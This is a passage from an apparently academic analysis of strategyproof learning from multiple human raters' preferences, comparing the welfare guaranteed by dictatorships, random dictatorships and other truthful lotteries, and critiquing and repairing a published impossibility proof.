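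The loss is larger because rater 1 also likes a2. If a2 were worth nothing to rater 1, its total would be 4, and the loss factor would be 4 instead of nearly 5. In the short version of their proof, Kleine Buening and colleagues say the loss arises when the other raters' rewards are negatively correlated with the dictator's. But in the example from the full proof, the correlation is almost exactly zero. Rater 1 agrees with the others that a2 is good and a4 is bad, but disagrees about a1 and a3. With rewards between 0 and 1, complete opposition would give a factor of only k − 1.

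A deterministic truthful learner can't use the strength of raters' preferences, but the rankings alone are enough to find the right answer here. Four of the five raters put a2 first and the fifth puts it second, so counting first choices would select it.

No one in this example would have a reason to lie to a learner that averages unit-range rewards, either. If all five raters are honest, that learner picks a2, the favourite of raters 2 to 5. Rater 1 would rather have a1, but no lie could lower a2's total below 4 or raise a1's above 1. The averaging learner therefore reaches the optimum with honest reports, while the strategyproof learner gets a fifth of it.

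The strategyproof learner does so badly because it must also prevent lies in every other situation. Suppose we keep rater 1 as the dictator but add an exception that if the other four raters all have the same favourite, the learner picks that answer instead. This fixes the example, but the learner is no longer strategyproof. For instance, suppose raters 2, 3 and 4 put a2 first, while rater 5 ranks the answers a3, a2, a4, a1. The four don't agree, so the learner picks rater 1's favourite, a1, which is worth nothing to rater 5. If rater 5 pretends to like a2 best, the exception applies and the learner picks a2, which is worth 0.99 to rater 5.

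The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem implies that any other exception would also give some rater an incentive to lie somewhere. A developer who insists on strategyproofness therefore accepts a poor choice in cases where nobody would have lied, to remove the incentive to lie in other cases.

### How a dictatorship can do far worse than 1/k

The guarantee of 1/k depends on the unit-range scale. Suppose rater 1 ranks the answers as before but cares only a hundredth as much, so that their rewards are 0.01, 0.0099, 0.0001 and 0. By the scale argument, a truthful learner can't respond to this change, so it still picks a1. The total for a1 is now 0.01 and the total for a2 is 4.0099, so the loss factor is about 401.

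In general, multiplying rater 1's rewards by a number c between 0 and 1 gives a loss factor of

(k − 1)/c + 1 − δ

This is k − δ when c is 1, and it grows without limit as c approaches 0. The suboptimality only rises from 0.798 in the original example to just under 0.8 when rater 1 cares a hundredth as much. The other four raters were already getting nothing, so the ratio worsens almost entirely because a1 is worth less to the dictator.

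A dictator with ordinary tastes can do just as much harm. Suppose four of five raters value a at 0.01 and b at 0, while the fifth values b at 1 and a at 0. If one of the four is the dictator, the learner picks a, which is worth 0.04 in total, although b is worth 1. In the worst case that Wojtowicz and colleagues find, one person or a small group likewise feels strongly about something and the large majority leans slightly the other way. They measure welfare relative to a model that picks between two options at random, so a person's welfare can be negative. On that scale, choosing a gives a total welfare of −0.48. They prove that if welfare counts more than one person, no dictatorship can guarantee any fixed positive share of the optimal welfare on this scale.

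Putting everyone on a common scale does not always bring the factor back to k. Much of the research on voting rescales each person's values so that they add up to 1. On this scale, the loss factor of the best deterministic truthful rule grows in proportion to km, the number of voters times the number of alternatives, even if the rule can use everyone's exact values. Bhaskar and Ghosh proved this in 2018, as reported in *Revisiting the Distortion of Distributed Voting* (Filos-Ratsikas and Voudouris, 2023).

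The extra factor of m comes from a dictator who is nearly indifferent between all the answers. Suppose there are five raters and four answers, and each rater's values add up to 1. The dictator may value a1 at just over 1/4 and each of the others at just under 1/4. If the other four raters value a2 at almost 1 and the rest at almost 0, a1 is worth about 0.25 in total and a2 about 4.25, so the loss factor is about 17. The unit-range scale would stretch the dictator's tiny preference for a1 to 1.

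The loss can't get much larger than this. As Filos-Ratsikas and Voudouris explain, the dictator's favourite answer must be worth at least 1/m to the dictator, and no answer can be worth more than k in total, so the factor never exceeds km, which is 20 in this example.

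## Can choosing by lottery do better?

A developer who names a dictator in advance may pick a rater with unusual tastes or very weak preferences. The developer could instead draw the dictator by lot, so that no single rater always decides.

### Drawing the dictator by lot

In a random dictatorship, the learner draws one of the k raters, each with probability 1/k, and chooses that rater's favourite answer. No rater gains by lying, because a rater's report matters only if the learner draws that rater, and then an honest report gets them their favourite.

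In the five-rater example, the random dictatorship picks a2 four times out of five, so its expected total is about 4.19. That is 84 per cent of the optimum, compared with 20 per cent for a dictatorship of rater 1. Even if rater 1 cares only a hundredth as much, the random dictatorship gets 80 per cent.

As long as no reward is negative, a random dictatorship always secures at least 1/k of the optimal welfare. Write Mᵢ for the reward that rater i gets from their own favourite answer. Then

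expected total ≥ (M₁ + … + Mₖ) / k ≥ (total of the best answer) / k

The left-hand inequality holds because the learner picks rater i's favourite answer, worth Mᵢ to them, with probability at least 1/k, and every other answer is worth at least 0 to them. The right-hand inequality holds because no answer is worth more than Mᵢ to rater i, so no answer's total exceeds the sum of all the Mᵢ.

This argument doesn't require a common scale across raters. When each person's values add up to 1, a fixed dictatorship's loss factor can approach km, but a random dictatorship's never exceeds k. Giving every rater an equal chance provides the best guarantee. With unequal chances, the learner can guarantee only a share of the optimal welfare equal to the smallest chance, because the rater least likely to be drawn may be the only one who cares about the outcome.

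The guarantee is about expected welfare, so a developer who draws one rater and deploys that person's favourite policy for good may still end up with a1. Wojtowicz and colleagues note that drawing a new rater for every query has the same expected effect. They also prove that a single fixed model that randomises its answers can give every rater the same expected welfare as the lottery, either exactly or as closely as the developer likes. Ordinary pooled training itself becomes a random dictatorship if the labels are noiseless and the same mix of raters labels every query.

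A random dictatorship can still reduce welfare by a factor of about k. Dutta, Peters and Sen (2005), in *Strategy-proof Cardinal Decision Schemes*, describe 1,000 people choosing among 1,001 alternatives. Each person has a different favourite, but they all share a second choice. A random dictatorship never picks that second choice, because it is nobody's favourite. Suppose everyone values it at almost 1, their own favourite at 1 and everything else at almost 0. The lottery then produces total welfare of about 1, while the shared second choice would produce almost 1,000.

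### Which other lotteries are truthful?

A lottery can pick an alternative that is nobody's favourite, so a developer might look for one that sometimes picks the shared second choice. Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, worked out what is possible when the rule uses only rankings. In his setting, each voter ranks the alternatives without ties, and the rule gives each alternative a probability. Reporting the true ranking must be best for the voter under any rewards that fit that ranking.

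Gibbard proves that every truthful rule of this kind is a probability mixture of unilateral rules and duples. A unilateral rule depends only on one fixed voter's reported preferences. A duple chooses only between two fixed alternatives. In a mixture, a lottery with fixed odds decides which of these rules to apply.

Random dictatorship is one such mixture. Gibbard describes it as putting all the ballots in a hat and drawing one. In his other main example, the names of the alternatives go in the hat, two are drawn, and a majority vote decides between them. A voter's ballot can affect the result only through how it ranks those two, so ranking the one they like less higher can only hurt them.

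Conversely, as Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen state in their version of the theorem, any mixture of truthful unilateral rules and truthful duples is truthful. The parts have to be truthful because being unilateral doesn't guarantee it. For example, a rule that always picks rater 1's last choice is unilateral, but rater 1 would submit their ranking in reverse.

The theorem relies on honesty being best for every set of rewards that fits a ranking. Suppose a rater ranks four answers a, b, c, d and considers swapping b and c. If the swap raised the combined probability of a, b and c, a rater who valued those three at almost 1 and d at almost 0 would gain from it. If the swap lowered that probability, a similar rater whose true order was a, c, b, d would gain by reporting a, b, c, d. So the combined probability must stay the same, and by the same reasoning, so must the probability of a alone. The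 swap can therefore only move probability between b and c. Dutta and colleagues explain that this makes rules based on rankings much easier to analyse. If a rule can also use strengths of preference, changing the value of one answer might shift the probabilities of all of them.

Gibbard considers all these mixtures "grossly defective" as ways for a community to decide. Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen report that Barberà is more hopeful and thinks the class is rich and contains many reasonable rules. They propose judging each rule by the share of optimal welfare it guarantees.

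Gibbard shows that with at least three alternatives, a truthful rule that never picks something everyone ranks below another alternative must be a random dictatorship, which draws a rater at random and picks that rater's favorite. But in the earlier case where the raters split evenly between a and b but all value c at 0.9, a random dictatorship gives each of them an expected reward of 0.5, so they would all prefer c for certain. Only a dictatorship by one fixed rater can be truthful and always avoid lotteries that everyone would trade for something else.

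The theorem doesn't directly apply to raters who are indifferent between some answers. Gibbard's counterexample is a serial dictatorship, in which a second person, the "prime henchman", chooses among the alternatives that tie as the dictator's favourites. This rule is truthful, but it isn't a mixture of unilateral rules and duples. However, any truthful rule that accepts ties must behave like such a mixture when nobody reports a tie. A limit proved using only strict rankings therefore applies to these rules too.

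### A lottery that the published proof leaves out

Kleine Buening and colleagues claim that learners choosing by lottery face the same bounds as deterministic ones. The argument below is from their March 2025 preprint. In the NeurIPS abstract, they still make the claim for every strategyproof learner.

Kleine Buening and colleagues' proof turns rankings into rewards, as in the deterministic case, and then uses a version of Gibbard's theorem. But they state that version for mixtures of dictatorships and duples, and dictatorships are only some of the unilateral rules.

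The proof's example has k answers a1, …, ak and K more answers b1, …, bK, where K is large. Rater i likes ai best, and all the raters share one of the b answers as their second choice. Each duple covers only two answers, so some b answer has at most a 2/K chance of being chosen by a duple. The proof uses this answer, say b1, as the shared second choice. Dictatorships never pick b1, because it is nobody's favourite. The learner therefore almost always picks something that at most one rater likes, and gets about 1/k of the optimum.

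A learner can also draw a rater at random and then flip a coin between that rater's top two answers. Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen mention the version with one fixed rater as an example of a unilateral truthful rule that isn't a dictatorship. A rater who reports honestly gets, in expectation, the average of their two highest rewards, and no other pair of answers has a higher average. Drawing the rater at random keeps the rule truthful.

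In the proof's example, this learner picks b1 half the time, which is worth almost k in total. The other half of the time it picks some rater's favourite, which is worth about 1. Its share of the optimum is therefore about

(k/2 + 1/2) / k = (k + 1) / (2k)

With five raters the share is 0.6, three times the 0.2 that the theorem allows, so the suboptimality is about 0.4 instead of 0.8. As the number of raters grows, the share falls towards one half rather than zero.

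The proof's example therefore doesn't establish the bound for lotteries. The bound could still be true, because the top-two rule may do worse in other cases. Suppose every rater has two favourites that nobody else likes, ranks the shared answer third, and values all three at almost 1. The top-two rule then never picks the shared answer, and its share of the optimum drops to about 1/k. A developer could draw from each rater's top three instead, but that rule would fail if the shared answer came fourth.

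### Moving the shared answer down the ranking

We can repair the proof for learners that use only rankings by choosing the shared answer's rank to suit the learner:

1. Shuffle the names of the answers at random, run the learner on the shuffled names, and translate its choice back. This new learner is a mixture of renamed copies of the old one. It is therefore still truthful, and its worst-case ratio is at least as good. Any limit on what shuffled learners can guarantee is also a limit for the original.
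2. Apply Gibbard's theorem to the shuffled learner. Its duples now draw every pair of answers with equal probability, so any given answer is in the pair with probability 2/m. Its unilateral rules can't favour an answer by name, so they give a fixed probability to the consulted rater's first choice, another to the second choice, and so on.
3. Write p(r) for the overall probability that the learner consults one rater and picks the answer in that rater's r-th place. These probabilities add up to at most 1. So for any number R, at least one of the first R places has a p(r) of at most 1/R.
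4. Put the shared answer in that place for every rater. Above it, give each rater r − 1 private favourites. Each rater values these and the shared answer at almost 1, and everything else at almost 0.

The shared answer is worth almost k in total, and every other answer is worth at most about 1. The learner picks the shared answer with probability at most 1/R + 2/m. Its share of the optimum is therefore at most about

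1/k + 1/R + 2/m

For the top-two rule, p(1) and p(2) are both one half and p(3) is zero, so this method puts the shared answer third.

The example needs at least k(R − 1) + 1 answers to leave room for all the private favourites. With five raters, R = 10 requires 46 answers and gives a limit of about 0.34, while R = 100 requires 496 answers and gives a limit of about 0.21. So the repaired argument reaches 1/k only as the number of answers tends to infinity. With few answers, a truthful lottery can guarantee more than 1/k, as Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen show.

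The suboptimality bound follows in the same way. The best answer has an average reward of almost 1, and the learner's is lower by at least about 1 − 1/k − 1/R − 2/m, which approaches (k − 1)/k as R and m grow. But the length limit on reward vectors matters more here than in the deterministic case. A vector with r rewards close to 1 has a length of about √r, so scaling it down to length 1 can make the suboptimality up to ten times smaller when R is 100.

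### Why strengths of preference need another proof

Kleine Buening and colleagues intend their theorem to cover every strategyproof learner, including those that use strengths of preference. Their translation from rankings to rewards isn't enough for this, because it gives each ranking only one set of rewards, while Gibbard's theorem requires honesty to be best for every set that fits the ranking.

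The proof's conversion can turn a truthful learner into a voting rule that isn't truthful in Gibbard's sense. This happens with the earlier learner that consults only one rater and offers a choice between b for certain and a coin flip between a and c. The conversion treats a voter who ranks the answers a, b, c as a rater with rewards 1, 0.99 and 0, so the rule picks b. It treats a voter who ranks them a, c, b as a rater who values b at 0, so the rule flips the coin. But someone whose true ranking is a, b, c might value b at only 0.3. An honest ranking gets them b, while swapping b and c gets them the coin flip, which is worth 0.5 to them.

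Deterministic rules don't have this problem, because a voter's ranking determines which of two answers they prefer. Learners that use only rankings don't have it either. They treat all raters with the same ranking alike, so if the learner is strategyproof for every reward vector, the voting rule meets Gibbard's condition.

For this step, Kleine Buening and colleagues cite Gibbard's 1978 paper, published a year after his theorem on rankings. Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen explain that the 1978 result goes beyond rankings, but only for rules with finitely many possible messages. It doesn't cover rules in which people report their values directly, and its proof relies on the number of messages being finite.

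### A bound for every truthful learner

A short argument proves the ratio bound for all truthful learners, including those that use lotteries or strengths of preference. The proof requires a prompt with at least k answers, each with its own feature.

Suppose each of k raters has a different favourite, which they value at a small number ε, and values everything else at 0. The learner's probabilities add up to 1, so it must choose at least one of these favourites with probability at most 1/k. Suppose this is rater 3's favourite, and its value to them rises from ε to 1.

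This changes only the scale of rater 3's rewards. By the scale argument, a truthful learner can't give rater 3 a better or worse lottery. Rater 3 cares about only one answer, so the learner must choose that answer with the same probability as before. That answer's total is now 1, and no other answer's total is more than ε. The learner's expected total is therefore at most 1/k + ε, while the optimum is 1. With five raters and ε = 0.01, the learner gets at most 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.208, or 20.8 per cent of the optimum.

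The raters in this example are indifferent between most of the answers. This doesn't invalidate the argument, because it doesn't use Gibbard's theorem. Replacing the zeros with tiny, distinct rewards would also change the bound only slightly.

Since ε can be as small as we like, no truthful learner can guarantee more than 1/k of the optimum when rewards are non-negative and may differ in scale. A random dictatorship guarantees 1/k, so the best possible loss factor is exactly k if there are at least k answers. The ratio in Kleine Buening and colleagues' corollary is therefore correct for lotteries under these assumptions, although their proof doesn't establish it.

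The example relies on one rater caring far more than the others, so it doesn't work on the unit-range scale, where everyone's favourite is worth 1. It also doesn't give the suboptimality of (k − 1)/k. The best answer is worth 1 to one rater and nothing to the rest, so the optimal average is 1/k. With five raters, the optimum is 0.2 and the learner achieves at most about 0.04, so the shortfall is about 0.16, far below the 0.8 in the theorem. This argument therefore doesn't establish the theorem's additive bound for lotteries that use strengths of preference.

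### What unanimity adds

No full description is known yet of the truthful lotteries that may use strengths of preference, but there is one for those that are also unanimous, meaning that they choose an answer for certain if it is everyone's favourite. Aanund Hylland proved in an unpublished 1980 paper that such rules must be random dictatorships. Dutta and colleagues state the theorem this way: if there are at least three alternatives and each voter has a single favourite, a rule is truthful and unanimous if and only if it is a random dictatorship with fixed odds. The odds needn't be even, so the theorem includes plain dictatorships.

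Dutta and colleagues also give a simpler proof, which starts with two raters. Suppose rater 1 likes a best, while rater 2 likes b best and a almost as much. Rater 2 could claim to like a best, and a unanimous rule would then have to choose a. Rater 2 must do at least as well by being honest, so nearly all the probability must go to a and b. The split between them can't depend on the rest of rater 1's report, because rater 1 would then send whichever report gave a the larger share. Further steps show that the split is the same for every pair of answers and that an answer gets no probability if it is neither rater's favourite. The proof extends the result to larger groups by treating two raters as one person and building up from the smaller group.

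Hylland's theorem covers some of what the additive bound leaves open. If each of k raters has a different favourite and all share a second choice worth almost 1, any truthful and unanimous learner gets a total welfare of about 1 instead of almost k, so its suboptimality approaches (k − 1)/k. This result holds on the unit-range scale, needs only k + 1 answers, and applies even to learners that use strengths of preference.

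Requiring unanimity excludes lotteries that can do better in some cases. The top-two rule isn't unanimous, because it picks the raters' second choices half the time even when they all share a favourite. If they also value everything else at almost 0, it gets only about half the optimum. But in the five-rater case with a shared second choice, it gets 0.6 of the optimum, while an even random dictatorship gets 0.2. The remaining open question is whether a learner that uses strengths but isn't unanimous can keep its suboptimality clearly below (k − 1)/k, however many answers there are. Neither Hylland's theorem nor the direct argument rules this out.

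The theorem also needs a wide range of possible preferences. Dutta and colleagues study voters who can't perceive very small differences in value, so any two different values must be at least some fixed amount apart. They construct a truthful and unanimous rule for such voters that isn't a random dictatorship. But as the fixed amount shrinks towards zero, truthful and unanimous rules must approach random dictatorships wherever they converge. When voters can have ties for first place, the only reasonable truthful rules are "weak random dictatorships", according to *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences* (2015).

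A developer has more truthful rules to choose from when a model answers many prompts than when it answers only one. If every prompt offers two answers, the learner can hold a separate majority vote on each prompt, which is one of the truthful rules that Wojtowicz and colleagues construct. This rule is unanimous but isn't a random dictatorship. The classical theorems don't exclude it, because they assume a wider range of preferences over whole policies than linear rewards allow.

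### When rewards can be negative

The 1/k guarantee requires that nobody gets less than 0 from someone else's favourite. In the earlier case, four of five raters slightly prefer a, which is worth 0.04 in total, while the fifth strongly prefers b, which is worth 1. A random dictatorship picks a with probability 0.8, so its expected total is 0.232. This is slightly more than the guaranteed fifth of the optimum, which is 1.

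Wojtowicz and colleagues use a scale on which a coin flip between the two answers scores zero. The random dictatorship scores −0.288 on this scale, so it now does worse than ignoring everybody, even though the lottery and the raters' preferences haven't changed.

They prove that the loss factor on this scale is unbounded for a random dictatorship, just as it is for a fixed one. This holds whatever odds the developer sets, provided welfare counts more than one person.

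The case of two answers, a and b, shows why changing the raters' odds of being drawn doesn't help. Of any two raters, at least one is drawn with probability at most one half. If that rater strongly prefers b and everyone else slightly prefers a, the best policy picks b. The lottery picks a at least half the time, so it does no better than the coin flip.

Other truthful learners can't avoid the problem either. Suppose rater 1 prefers a and everyone else prefers b. If only rater 1 cares strongly, a is best. If only rater 2 cares strongly, b is best. These cases differ only in the scale of the raters' rewards, so a truthful learner must choose a with the same probability in both. If that probability is at most one half, the learner does no better than a coin flip when a is best. Otherwise, it does worse than a coin flip when b is best.

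## Does the factor count raters, rater types or possible answers?

In the proof that a truthful lottery can lose a factor of k, each of the k raters has a different favourite. But the loss can be much smaller than k if the raters hold only a handful of different views, or if the learner has only a few answers to choose from.

### Raters who want the same thing

Two raters belong to the same type if their reward vectors point the same way. They rank all policies identically, although one may care more than the other. Suppose k raters fall into T types, and the members of each type value one answer of their own and nothing else. The argument for single raters then extends to types:

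1. Let every rater value their type's answer at a small number ε. The learner must choose at least one of the T answers, say type 3's, with probability at most 1/T.
2. Raise the value that one member of type 3 places on this answer from ε to 1. By the scale argument, the answer's probability can't change.
3. Do the same for the other members of type 3, one at a time. The probability stays the same at every step.
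4. If type 3 has n members, its answer is now worth n in total, and every other answer is worth at most kε. The learner's expected total is therefore at most n/T + kε, while the optimum is n.

Since ε can be arbitrarily small, no truthful learner can guarantee more than 1/T of the optimum, however many raters there are. The argument has to change the rewards one rater at a time because strategyproofness only rules out gains from a single rater's lie. Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen use the same technique to show that replacing every voter with the same number of copies never improves the best possible guarantee. The 1/T limit holds even if the learner knows everyone's type in advance, because the argument changes only how much raters care.

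A developer who knows the types can reach this limit by picking one of the T types uniformly at random and then choosing the favourite answer of any member of that type. All members of a type share a favourite, so each type gets its favourite with probability at least 1/T. As with random dictatorship, this guarantees at least 1/T of the optimal welfare if no reward is negative.

Type membership has to be public, meaning the developer can establish it without relying on the raters' reports. Suppose the learner instead sorts raters into types by their reports and finds four. A member of type 1 could report a slightly different vector with the same favourite. The learner would then count five types and choose that favourite with probability 2/5 instead of 1/4.

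Groups that a developer can observe, such as countries, will rarely contain only one type. A theorem by Filos-Ratsikas and Voudouris about voters in districts covers this case. If each district's own rule loses at most a factor δ, and a lottery picks evenly among the district winners, the total loss factor is at most on the order of δ times the number of districts. If everyone in a group has the same type, δ is 1. But if a group has 250 members who all want different things, drawing one of them can lose a factor of 250 within the group. With four such groups, the guarantee falls back to 1/1,000.

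If the developer doesn't know the types, it can still draw a rater at random. Each type's favourite then wins with a probability at least equal to that type's share of the raters, so the lottery guarantees a fraction of the optimum equal to the smallest type's share.

If 1,000 raters fall into four types of 250 each, picking a rater at random is equivalent to picking a type at random, and either method guarantees a quarter of the optimal welfare. The general guarantee of 1/k, where k is the number of raters, would be only a thousandth.

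Now suppose the 1,000 raters are split into types with shares of 70, 20, 9 and 1 per cent, so the smallest type has ten members. The table shows how much of the optimal welfare each lottery achieves in two cases. In the first, the ten members of the smallest type value their answer at 1 and everyone else's rewards are negligible. In the second, all 1,000 raters value their own type's answer at 1.

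| | Draw a rater | Draw a type |
|---|---|---|
| Only the smallest type cares | 1% | 25% |
| Everyone cares equally | 77% | 36% |

Drawing a type improves the worst case from 1 per cent to 25 per cent, but it gives a member of the smallest type 70 times as much influence as a member of the largest. If everyone cares equally, drawing a type therefore achieves less than half the welfare that drawing a rater would.

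For a deterministic learner, the number of types matters less than the size of the dictator's type. The earlier example with five raters has only two types, rater 1 and the other four, yet the loss factor is almost 5 because rater 1 is alone in their type. On the unit-range scale, a dictator's favourite is worth 1 to every member of their type, so a dictatorship guarantees at least a fraction of the optimum equal to that type's share of the raters. If membership is public, the developer can choose a dictator from the largest type, which guarantees at least 1/T of the optimum, and 70 per cent with the unequal shares above.

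### When there are few answers

A learner can also ignore the raters and choose each of the m answers with probability 1/m, so nobody can gain by lying to it. Its expected total is the average of the m answers' totals, which is at least 1/m of the highest total if no reward is negative. With ten answers and 1,000 raters, this learner guarantees 10 per cent of the highest total, while a random dictatorship guarantees only 0.1 per cent.

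No truthful learner can guarantee more than the better of these two lotteries does. If there are at least k answers, the limit is 1/k, as the previous section showed. If there are fewer than k, we can split the raters into m types, one for each answer, and the argument for types gives a limit of 1/m. So with non-negative rewards and one feature per answer, the exact loss factor is the smaller of k and m. If the types are public, T replaces k.

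*Maximization of Relative Social Welfare on Truthful Cardinal Voting Schemes* (Lee, 2013) reaches the same limit of about 1/m for m voters and m candidates. Unlike the scale argument, Lee's argument assumes that truthful rules use only rankings, which is not true of lotteries.

A proof that lotteries lose a factor of k must therefore use at least as many answers as raters. With 1,000 raters, Kleine Buening and colleagues' example uses 1,400 answers to bring the suboptimality within 0.01 of (k − 1)/k. The repaired version of their proof needs many more.

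The bound for deterministic learners holds even with only three answers. With three answers and 1,000 raters on the unit-range scale, a dictatorship may achieve as little as a thousandth of the optimum, while choosing an answer at random always achieves at least a third. So when there are few answers, most of the factor k arises because deterministic learners can't choose at random.

### When every rater's favourite is worth 1

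The limits of 1/T and 1/m don't carry over to the unit-range scale. There, Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen show that a truthful lottery can guarantee more than 1/m when there are many answers. With probability 3/4, their rule chooses any answer at random. With probability 1/4, it draws a rater and chooses at random from that rater's √m favourite answers, rounding √m down. It guarantees at least

0.37 × m^(−3/4)

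of the optimum for any number of raters from two upwards. With 10,000 answers, m^(3/4) is 1,000, so the loss factor is at most about 2,700, compared with 10,000 for a learner that ignores everyone. If there are fewer than 2,700 raters, a random dictatorship has the better guarantee.

The proof begins by showing that the worst case for such a rule has all rewards close to 0 or 1, so each rater either likes an answer or gets almost nothing from it. With 10,000 answers, there are then three cases:

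- At most 20 per cent of raters like the best answer. Every rater likes at least one answer, so a random answer is worth at least 1/10,000 on average. The random choice alone therefore secures (3/4 × 1/10,000) / 0.2, or 0.0375 per cent of the optimum.
- Raters like at least five answers each on average. A random answer is then worth at least 5/10,000 on average, which again secures 0.0375 per cent.
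- More than 20 per cent of raters like the best answer, but raters like fewer than five answers on average. At most about 5 per cent of raters can then like more than 100 answers, so at least 15 per cent or so have the best answer among their top 100. The rule chooses it with a probability of about 1/4 × 0.15 × 1/100, which is also 0.0375 per cent.

Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen also prove that, with many voters, no truthful rule that uses only rankings can guarantee more than a constant times m^(−2/3). The same limit applies to rules that use strengths of preference but depend on only one randomly drawn voter.

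Their bad case for 10,000 answers has 10,463 raters. Of these, 9,999 each have a different favourite and value everything else at almost 0. The other 464 each like their own set of 21 answers, and no two sets overlap. All 464 rank the same answer just below their 21 and value it at almost 1. That shared answer is worth almost 464 in total, and no other answer is worth much more than 2.

A truthful rule that treats all answers alike can't choose a rater's 22nd choice more often than any of the 21 above it, because the rater would then gain by swapping the two in their report. So even when the rule draws one of the 464, who make up 4.4 per cent of the raters, it chooses the shared answer at most once in 22 times. Majority votes between two randomly chosen answers choose it even less often. The rule therefore achieves at most about 0.64 per cent of the optimum, a loss factor of about 155.

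Lee's proposed rule for closing the gap between m^(−3/4) and m^(−2/3) doesn't achieve the claimed rate, and the last case of the proof contains an error in an exponent. The rule draws a rater, then half the time chooses their favourite answer and otherwise chooses at random from their top m^(1/3) answers. Suppose a fraction m^(−1/6) of raters like m^(1/3) answers each, and rank a shared answer they also like just below those. Each of the other raters likes a single answer, and these answers are spread evenly over a separate half of the list. Lee's rule then never chooses the shared answer, and its share of the optimum can fall to the order of m^(−5/6), below what Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen's rule guarantees.

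The result holds again if the learner chooses an answer at random half the time, instead of always choosing the drawn rater's favourite. Let w be the fraction of raters who like the best answer.

Suppose first that at least half of these raters have the best answer among their top m^(1/3) answers. The rule then chooses the best answer through a rater's list with probability at least w/(4m^(1/3)), while its random choices secure at least 1/(2mw) of the optimum. The first term rises with w and the second falls, and their sum is always at least 0.7 × m^(−2/3).

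Otherwise, at least w/2 of all raters like more than m^(1/3) answers, so the random choices alone guarantee m^(−2/3)/4. The repaired rule therefore always guarantees at least m^(−2/3)/4, and its loss factor for 10,000 answers is at most about 1,860. So for truthful rules that use only rankings, the loss on the unit-range scale grows in proportion to m^(2/3) when there are enough raters.

### Three answers, and what strengths of preference add

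With only three answers, Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen obtain much tighter figures for large numbers of raters:

| Truthful rule | Guaranteed share of the optimum |
|---|---|
| Random answer | 0.333 |
| Random dictatorship | 0.5 |
| Best rule that uses only rankings and consults one rater | 0.610 to 0.611 |
| Best rule that uses only rankings | 0.616 to 0.641 |
| A rule that also uses strengths of preference | more than 0.660 |

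The last rule beats every truthful rule that uses only rankings. It is a random dictatorship 29 per cent of the time, and otherwise uses a "quadratic lottery" that Feige and Tennenholtz designed. This lottery draws one rater. If that rater reports that their middle answer is worth β, it chooses their first, second and third choices with these probabilities:

- first: (4 − β²)/6
- second: (1 + 2β)/6
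- third: (1 − β)²/6

If the middle answer's true value to the rater is α, reporting β lowers their expected reward by (α − β)²/6. Reporting honestly is therefore strictly best for the rater, even though the strength of their preference affects the outcome.

The limit of m^(−2/3) doesn't cover rules that use strengths of preference and combine several raters' reports, and nobody has shown how much these rules can gain when there are many answers. Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen prove only that no truthful rule of this kind can guarantee 94 per cent of the optimum with three or more raters and three or more answers. They also prove that the loss factor grows at least in proportion to log m / log log m if raters may value two answers equally, but this proof needs far more answers than raters.

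### When each rater's rewards add up to 1

Bhaskar, Dani and Ghosh (2018) show in *Truthful and Near-Optimal Mechanisms for Welfare Maximization in Multi-Winner Elections* that a truthful lottery can keep the loss factor on this scale to the order of √(m log m). For a single winner, they use the harmonic rule, which Boutilier and colleagues had designed without requiring truthfulness. Half the time, this rule picks an answer uniformly at random. The other half, it draws a rater at random and picks their k-th choice with probability proportional to 1/k. A rater can't gain by ranking an answer above one they like better, because higher places always have higher probabilities.

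The guarantee has a short proof. If a rater values an answer at v, at most 1/v answers can be worth that much to them, so the answer is in place 1/v or better. Write H for the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m. When the rule draws this rater, it chooses the answer with probability at least v/H. If the best answer is worth w on average, the rule therefore chooses it with probability at least w/H when it draws a rater. A completely random answer is worth exactly 1/m on average. The rule's share of the optimum is at least

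½ × (w/H + 1/(mw)) ≥ 1/√(mH)

With 10,000 answers, H is about 9.8, so the loss factor is at most about 313.

Bhaskar and colleagues prove that no truthful rule based on rankings can reduce the loss below the order of √(m log m), even when choosing a single winner. Later work has improved this rate only for rules that need not be truthful. *Optimized Distortion and Proportional Fairness in Voting* (2022) reduces their loss to the order of √m, which matches a known lower bound. So when a learner sees only rankings, requiring truthfulness adds very little to the loss.

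Honest reports of how strongly voters value candidates would allow much higher welfare. Bhaskar and colleagues describe a rule in which each voter answers one yes-or-no question, whether they value a particular candidate above a randomly chosen threshold. With enough honest voters, the answers give a good enough estimate of each candidate's average value to reach nearly optimal welfare. But voters can manipulate this rule, so a strategyproof learner can't use it.

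The loss is smaller when each rater's rewards must add up to 1 than on the unit-range scale, because a rater who likes many answers can't then value each of them highly. In the bad case with 10,463 raters, 464 of them like 22 answers each. Under this limit, the shared answer would be worth only about 1/22 to each of those 464 raters.

With two answers, however, this scale increases the loss. A majority vote is optimal with unit-range rewards, but when rewards add up to 1, Bhaskar and colleagues find that the best truthful rule has a loss factor of 1.5. *Distortion in Social Choice Problems* (Anshelevich, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues, 2021) gives an example that shows why. Half the voters value both answers at about 1/2 but slightly prefer a, while the other half value b at 1 and a at 0. The average values are about 1/4 for a and 3/4 for b, but the votes are tied. A coin flip gets about 1/2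 on average, which is two thirds of the optimum.

The table compares the scales for 10,000 answers and any number of raters.

| Scale of rewards | Truthful rule | Loss factor at most |
|---|---|---|
| Any non-negative rewards | Random answer | 10,000 |
| Best answer worth 1, worst 0 | Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen | 2,700 |
| Best answer worth 1, worst 0 | Repaired version of Lee's rule | 1,860 |
| Rewards add up to 1 | Harmonic rule | 313 |

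A developer can therefore cut the guaranteed loss factor more than thirtyfold by changing the scale and adapting the rule to it, even if the raters' preferences stay the same.

### Many answers but few features

All the limits on truthful learners in this section come from arguments in which each answer has its own feature. These arguments therefore don't determine how the loss grows when the number of features d is fixed and the number of answers keeps rising.

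With non-negative rewards, a simple lottery keeps the loss factor to at most d, however many answers there are. The lottery picks uniformly at random from the d answers whose feature vectors span the largest volume. The feature vector of any other answer is a weighted sum of those d vectors, with weights between −1 and 1. If a weight were outside that range, swapping the answer in would increase the volume. Because rewards are linear and non-negative, no answer's total reward can exceed the sum of the d chosen answers' totals. The lottery's expected total reward is therefore at least 1/d of the optimum. If the feature vectors span fewer than d dimensions, fewer answers are enough.

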